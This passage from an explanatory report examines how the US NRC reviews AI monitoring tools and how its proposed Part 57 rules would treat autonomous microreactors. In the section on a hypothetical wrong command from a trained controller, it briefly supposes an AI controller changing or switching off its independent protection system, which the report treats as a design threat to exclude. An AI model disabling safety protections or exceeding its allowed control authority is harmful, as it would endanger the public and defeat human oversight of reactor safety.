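It would be wasteful to examine every monitoring tool as closely as this. In February 2026 the NRC published a method for deciding how much scrutiny one needs. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, set out its four factors:

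- how important the monitored equipment is to safety, using four existing NRC categories that run from RISC-1 (safety-related and significant to risk) to RISC-4 (neither)
- whether the tool describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
- what would follow if the tool malfunctioned or led someone to take the wrong action
- whether the technology is proven or novel.

A new kind of neural network that predicts when an emergency cooling pump will fail would rank high on all four. Iyengar did not give a rule for mixed cases, such as a proven method applied to a vital pump. Still, this way of ranking improves on the autonomy levels in one respect, because it treats the equipment's importance and the tool's function as separate factors. It is also close to the "graded" framework NEI had requested.

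The NRC is working on this partly because companies want monitoring to count towards legal requirements. Its rules require periodic tests of certain pumps and valves. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the agency, examines how monitoring could help meet those rules. At a meeting in May 2026, TerraPower described plans to use monitoring this way at its Natrium reactor in Wyoming, where the main safety-related components are air-operated valves. Engineers would use continuous data to decide when the valves need maintenance, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). The company hopes to eventually monitor nine units from one place.

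The vendors at the meeting spent much of their time discussing unreliable alarms and instruments. Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software, said that unreliable instruments cause most of the software's alarms. In one example, the control system showed an oil pump as running when it had stopped. No alarm had sounded, but the software detected the rising oil temperature. Giancarlo Lenci of Metroscope, another vendor, listed "alert noise" among the industry's problems. He added in his slides that engineers still judge an alert's severity from experience and that their decisions are hard to audit. He wanted AI to help weigh a diagnosis against its consequences and the cost of a false positive. That would give AI a more direct role in maintenance decisions, and reviewers would have to judge how it weighs these factors as well as how accurate it is.

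Someone also asked what authority the NRC has over monitoring equipment that is not safety-related. The staff said they were preparing for any application that uses monitoring to satisfy a regulatory requirement, particularly for testing. The NRC will therefore probably scrutinize a monitor most closely when it replaces a required test, much as under 10 CFR 50.59.

### The missing failure probability

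In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which notes that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. For a valve, engineers can estimate that probability by dividing the recorded failures by the number of times the plant needed it to operate.

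A model that misses a certain pattern of readings once will normally miss it every time, so its failure rate depends on how often the plant produces that pattern. Testing can help only if engineers run many tests that resemble real conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. By the same arithmetic, the 27 successes in the pump test are compatible with a system that misses one fault in ten, even if those 27 faults were typical. After retraining the model, engineers have to repeat most of the testing.

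Later NRC work has not solved this problem. The pump test measured performance on a simulator, the mock review did not settle how accurate the system must be, and Iyengar's four factors include the significance of a failure but not its probability.

Designers can partly avoid the problem by limiting what depends on the AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the three regulators called for a modular approach and continuous monitoring. If a conventional protection system will shut down the reactor whatever the AI does, reviewers can rely on that system's known failure rate. This works well for a tool that only gives advice, but it helps less when a licensee wants AI to replace a test, because the test was one of the safeguards.

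### Whether the US has rules for AI

In his Fierce Network opinion piece, Steve Saunders objects that the US has no regulations designed for AI in nuclear plants. He reports the NRC's reply that its existing rules are sufficient, and compares that position to Schrödinger's cat because the agency also acknowledges having no AI rules.

The two statements are compatible. The NRC's rules are largely neutral about technology, so a duty to show that an emergency pump will work applies whether a technician or a neural network checks it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status report on regulatory criteria* supports both statements. It found that the regulatory framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but that AI needs a digital platform, which must meet the existing requirements for plant instrumentation.

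Saunders is therefore right that there are no AI-specific rules but wrong to call the AI in plants "unregulated". He contrasts the US with "other nuclear powers" without naming one that has such rules. He also quotes a former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, who called a research firm's lack of concern "dangerous", but he does not describe an accident that the present rules would allow. One of the four reactors he counts belongs to Purdue University, which described its AI work for the NRC as a feasibility assessment.

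The NRC's reply is weaker on how it would apply those rules. SwRI found that the guidance on AI calculations covers AI systems but doesn't give reviewers a good way to judge them, and the NRC staff's working group ranked making no change among its less desirable options. A new regulation alone would not fix this, because a numerical limit on AI failures is of little use until someone can measure them.

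Few real cases have tested either position. Dennis has pointed to two older NRC evaluations of machine learning as precedents. But in June 2026 he said he was surprised at how "judicious" the industry had been about AI in safety applications, according to Nuclear News' *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI* (2026). The staff discussed regulatory considerations again at the September 2026 workshop, which the NRC listed among its accomplishments in November. The list included no guidance for reviewing a licensee's AI. Applicants still have to propose their own acceptance criteria, and Dennis has encouraged them to meet the staff and share drafts before they apply.

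## Rules for remote and autonomous operation of new reactors

In today's US plants, AI mostly advises people, and licensed operators work the reactor controls. Some developers want to build small reactors that could run with few people on site, or none. The NRC's Part 53 rules took effect on April 29, 2026, and two days later the agency proposed Part 57 for microreactors. Both give operators a smaller role at plants that would stay safe in an accident without anyone's help.

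### Why the older rules suit large plants

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which covers the existing plants, sets a minimum crew. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and a licensed operator must always be at the controls.

Filling four operator posts around the clock takes at least 17 people working 40 hours a week (4 × 168 / 40 = 16.8), not counting time for leave and training. That is one operator for every 59 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt plant, but it would be one for every 0.3 megawatts at a 5-megawatt microreactor. Operators' pay would therefore add 200 times as much to the cost of each unit of the microreactor's electricity.

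Part 50 also rules out load following, in which a plant's output changes automatically in response to outside signals. A large plant on a national grid can run at full power while other plants adjust their output. A microreactor that supplies a mine or a remote village may have no grid to rely on, and under Part 50 an operator would have to make each adjustment. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which proposes Part 57, acknowledges that the old staffing rules are "prescriptive" and would not suit most microreactors.

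### Part 53 and the general licence for operators

In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, which it described as the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades (NRC, 2026). The framework is open to any type of reactor. *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that it is performance-based, meaning that the NRC sets the result a plant must achieve and the applicant proposes how to achieve it. Applicants can base crew size on an analysis of the work, and automatic load following is allowed under certain conditions.

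Part 53 divides plants by whether their safety analysis relies on human action in an accident. If so, the NRC examines and licenses each operator, as it does now. If not, the plant can use generally licensed reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, without an application.

The NRC (2026) counted 915 comments on the rule in 152 submissions, the first of them from NEI, and spent about 30 pages of its reply on staffing, training and the design of controls. Even so, the agency treated the question of unattended reactors as unresolved. In the Part 57 notice, it called remote and autonomous operation an expected "paradigm shift" for the industry and for itself.

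### What Part 57 would allow

The NRC wanted a separate rule for microreactors, Part 57, because Part 53 also has to cover large, complex plants. For Part 57, the agency drew on how it regulates research reactors, many of them at universities, which produce up to tens of megawatts of heat.

To qualify, an applicant must show that a severe accident would expose people outside the plant to no more than a set dose of radiation. The applicant chooses a worst case, estimates how much radioactive material would escape from the fuel, and combines that with information about the site to calculate the dose. If people must act to keep the dose under the same limit, the plant is "operator-dependent" and its operators need individual licences. Otherwise it is "operator-independent", and generally licensed operators may run it.

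The company would train these operators and examine them using NRC-approved methods. The NRC would not approve the training programme in advance, give the examinations or require a medical check. It would receive a list of names once a year and could still inspect the programme and bar an individual.

The proposal distinguishes between observing plant data from outside the site (remote monitoring) and commanding the reactor from there (remote operation). TerraPower hopes to monitor nine units from one place, which would count as remote monitoring as long as the staff there could not operate the controls. For remote operation, the proposed definition of a control room allows it to be off-site.

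Other provisions show that the NRC expects some sites to have no personnel. If such a site uses more highly enriched fuel, the licensee would have to check its inventory of that fuel at least every six months instead of every twelve. The agency also does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants.

Part 57 would require the applicant to submit a staffing plan based on an analysis of what people need to do, rather than meet a table of minimum crew sizes. Once the NRC had approved the plan, any change would require a licence amendment. A company could presumably propose one operator for several reactors, but it would have to show that the operator could handle trouble at two of them at once, which is likely when a storm or a failed communications link affects them all.

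The NRC drafted rules that would permit remote and autonomous operation, then asked commenters whether it should allow either for plants with low accident consequences, and what further requirements or guidance its reviewers would need. So the agency had settled on how to classify operators before it knew how it would review the systems that might replace them.

### What people would still have to do

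Operators would keep several duties even at an operator-independent plant:

- Only a licensed person, generally or individually, could work the controls.
- Such a person would have to supervise refuelling when the reactor was shut down.
- Operators would need displays of the plant's safety systems, of possible damage to the core and of any leak, and a way to shut the reactor down by hand immediately. The NRC adapted many of the display requirements from those it adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.
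- In an emergency, a generally licensed operator could depart from the licence conditions to protect the public.

The NRC explains the last of these by saying it cannot predict every situation a plant might face. That is a sensible reason to keep a person available, but it is hard to reconcile with the relaxed rules on training and medical fitness, which assume that the person will have little effect on safety. Someone who has monitored a plant for two years without incident may be poorly prepared for an event nobody foresaw. Part 57 would require companies to keep their operators proficient but would let the companies decide how.

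The NRC notes that members of a very small, isolated crew are less likely to report one another and can more easily predict a "random" drug test. It suggests that people elsewhere could observe the crew by video. It would also require plants that cannot keep their tests unpredictable to combine their staff with other companies' staff in one testing pool.

Load following would require an automated control system, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in. Because any one of these would be enough, a reactor could adjust its own output with nobody watching it.

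### Two meanings of autonomy

The NRC's 2023 AI plan ties autonomy to training on data. Part 57 would instead define autonomous operation as performing the plant's functions "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input". A reactor that slows as it heats up and sheds heat to the surrounding air without pumps fits this definition well. A reactor controlled from minute to minute by a neural network arguably does not, since it relies on an active control system, but it would be at Level 4 in the AI plan if nobody oversaw it.

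The wording is ambiguous. "Input" could mean only what a person enters into the control system, and the NRC adds that active equipment as well as inherent features may carry out a plant's functions. An applicant could also propose its own definition, since Part 57 would allow this for many terms if the safety analysis supported the change.

This definition and the provisions on operators and load following do not distinguish learned control from pre-programmed control. An "automated control system" could be a few lines of fixed logic or a model trained on simulations. Treating the two alike is defensible where the controller cannot cause a serious accident. But a trained model, unlike fixed logic, has no written rule for reviewers to check, so it needs different evidence.

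Permission to run without operators therefore depends mainly on the reactor's physics and protective equipment. No one has to trust the control software, as long as it can't defeat those protections.

### A wrong command from an AI controller

In a hypothetical microreactor, a trained controller adjusts power by turning control drums, cylinders that absorb neutrons on one side. The controller could misread a sensor and raise the power when it should not.

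The effect depends on reactivity, a measure of how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. Suppose the wrong command adds 0.5% of reactivity, and each degree of warming in the core removes 0.005%. Power rises and the core warms until the two balance:

0.5 / 0.005 = 100 °C.

If the fuel can stand an extra 300 °C, the core settles at a higher temperature and no fuel fails. If the drums could add 2%, the same calculation gives a rise of 400 °C, which is more than the fuel can stand. The speed of the change also matters, because a sudden addition can push power and temperature well above the levels where they would settle.

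Designers can limit the eventual temperature rise to 200 °C, whatever the software commands, by adding a mechanical stop that prevents the drums from adding more than 1%. A slow motor limits the overshoot. Reviewers can check both without knowing anything about the neural network.

The next barrier is a conventional protection system with a fixed temperature limit. It needs its own sensors, since a bad reading may have caused the wrong command, and the controller must not be able to change the limit or switch the system off. A remote operator could also shut the reactor down, but only after noticing the problem and only if the communications link still worked. An operator-independent plant has to stay within the dose limit without the operator's help.

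How the NRC treated the AI would then depend on the plant's design. If physics, mechanical stops and the protection system would contain the controller's worst command, a mistake might lose the owner a night's electricity output but would not endanger the public. But if the plant stays within the limit only because the controller keeps working, for example by running a cooling system that has no independent backup, the AI would perform a safety function. The applicant would have to show how often the AI might fail, and nobody yet has a sound way to calculate that. The proposal's definition of defence in depth also excludes a design in which everything depends on one layer, "no matter how robust".

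The main question is therefore whether the accident analysis includes every harmful command that the controller could give. Part 57 classifies a plant by whether people need to act, but a plant that needs no action from anyone can still be vulnerable to a wrong one. The NRC recognises this for human errors. Some of its proposed rules on control rooms and fitness for duty depend on whether a "credible operator or maintenance error" could push the dose over the limit, and it asked commenters how to determine that. The same question applies to a controller, but credible errors are harder to identify for a neural network. The cautious approach is to assume that it may issue any command the hardware can carry out.

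Some of the flexibility in Part 57 could weaken this reasoning. Applicants could redefine "safety-related" for their own design, with justification, and choose an industry-approved quality assurance programme in place of the Part 50 requirements. Either choice could reduce the checks on a controller's software. Remote operation also adds a link that an attacker could target. The proposal would require a cybersecurity programme scaled to the possible consequences of an attack, so the level of protection would also depend heavily on identifying the worst case correctly.

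### Evidence from demonstration reactors

A developer with no operating record could gather evidence at a reactor that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from such projects. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

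With AI control, the difference between two reactors might be hard to see. They could have identical hardware, while the second runs a controller retrained on data from the first. The first reactor's demonstration would then be good evidence about the fuel and cooling but weaker evidence about the second reactor's software.

### Deadlines, budgets and independence

Much of the hurry comes from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without weighing the downsides of its caution. It directed the agency to overhaul its regulations, decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and set up a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers. Congress had already pushed in the same direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires the NRC to put strategies for regulating microreactors in place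 by July 2027.

Under Part 57, the agency hopes to issue an operating licence 6 to 12 months after accepting a complete application. It estimates savings of $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate, and assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, an average of 56 a year. The agency now oversees 94 power reactors.

The order set November 23, 2026 as the deadline for a final version. In mid-September, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) still listed the microreactor framework among the planned changes. The October rule on demonstration data, which the NRC described as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the order, amended Parts 50 and 53 but not Part 57. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final Part 57 since then, so the provisions on operators and autonomy remain proposals. On July 1, the NRC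 (2026) also proposed a broader package that would revise requirements at nearly every stage of a plant's life, including operation.

A proposed budget for 2027 would cut the NRC's funding by about 8% and remove nearly 200 posts, even as this work grows. Steve Saunders, the critic who counted four reactors using AI, argues that the regulator is losing the capacity to refuse. The administration, by contrast, complains that the NRC has refused or delayed too much.

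In the Part 57 notice, the NRC rejected requests from some companies and other interested parties to issue general licences for whole reactors, or to exempt some reactors from the usual licensing law. It concluded, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* also reports, that the Atomic Energy Act does not allow a general licence for an entire reactor, and it offered one for certain construction work instead. So the NRC can still refuse industry requests, at least when the law gives it little choice. Saunders is worried about a different kind of refusal, which takes specialists and time because reviewers must find a subtle flaw in an unfamiliar design and hold up a project that the White House wants.

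The agency may try to save some of that time by using AI itself. Power Magazine reported that the NRC was considering software to compare applications with approved designs, search for precedents and direct reviewers to the most important parts of a novel design. Searching for precedents will not help much with the first trained controller proposed for a commercial reactor.

Outside review may also shrink, because the executive order told the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the minimum the law requires. Under Part 57, the committee would still review each combined application for construction and operation, but it would concentrate on unique or novel features, which would probably include an AI controller.

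The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's orders on nuclear power had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this. "We make and we own our regulatory decisions," he told Murphy, adding that the agency would take more than 18 months to review an application if safety required it.

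Nieh's assurance is strongest for individual licences, where the NRC's staff judge the evidence. The think tank's criticism applies more directly to rules such as Part 57. If the White House can influence the NRC's dose limit or its definition of a credible error, it can affect which reactors run without operators, even though the agency still makes every later licensing decision.
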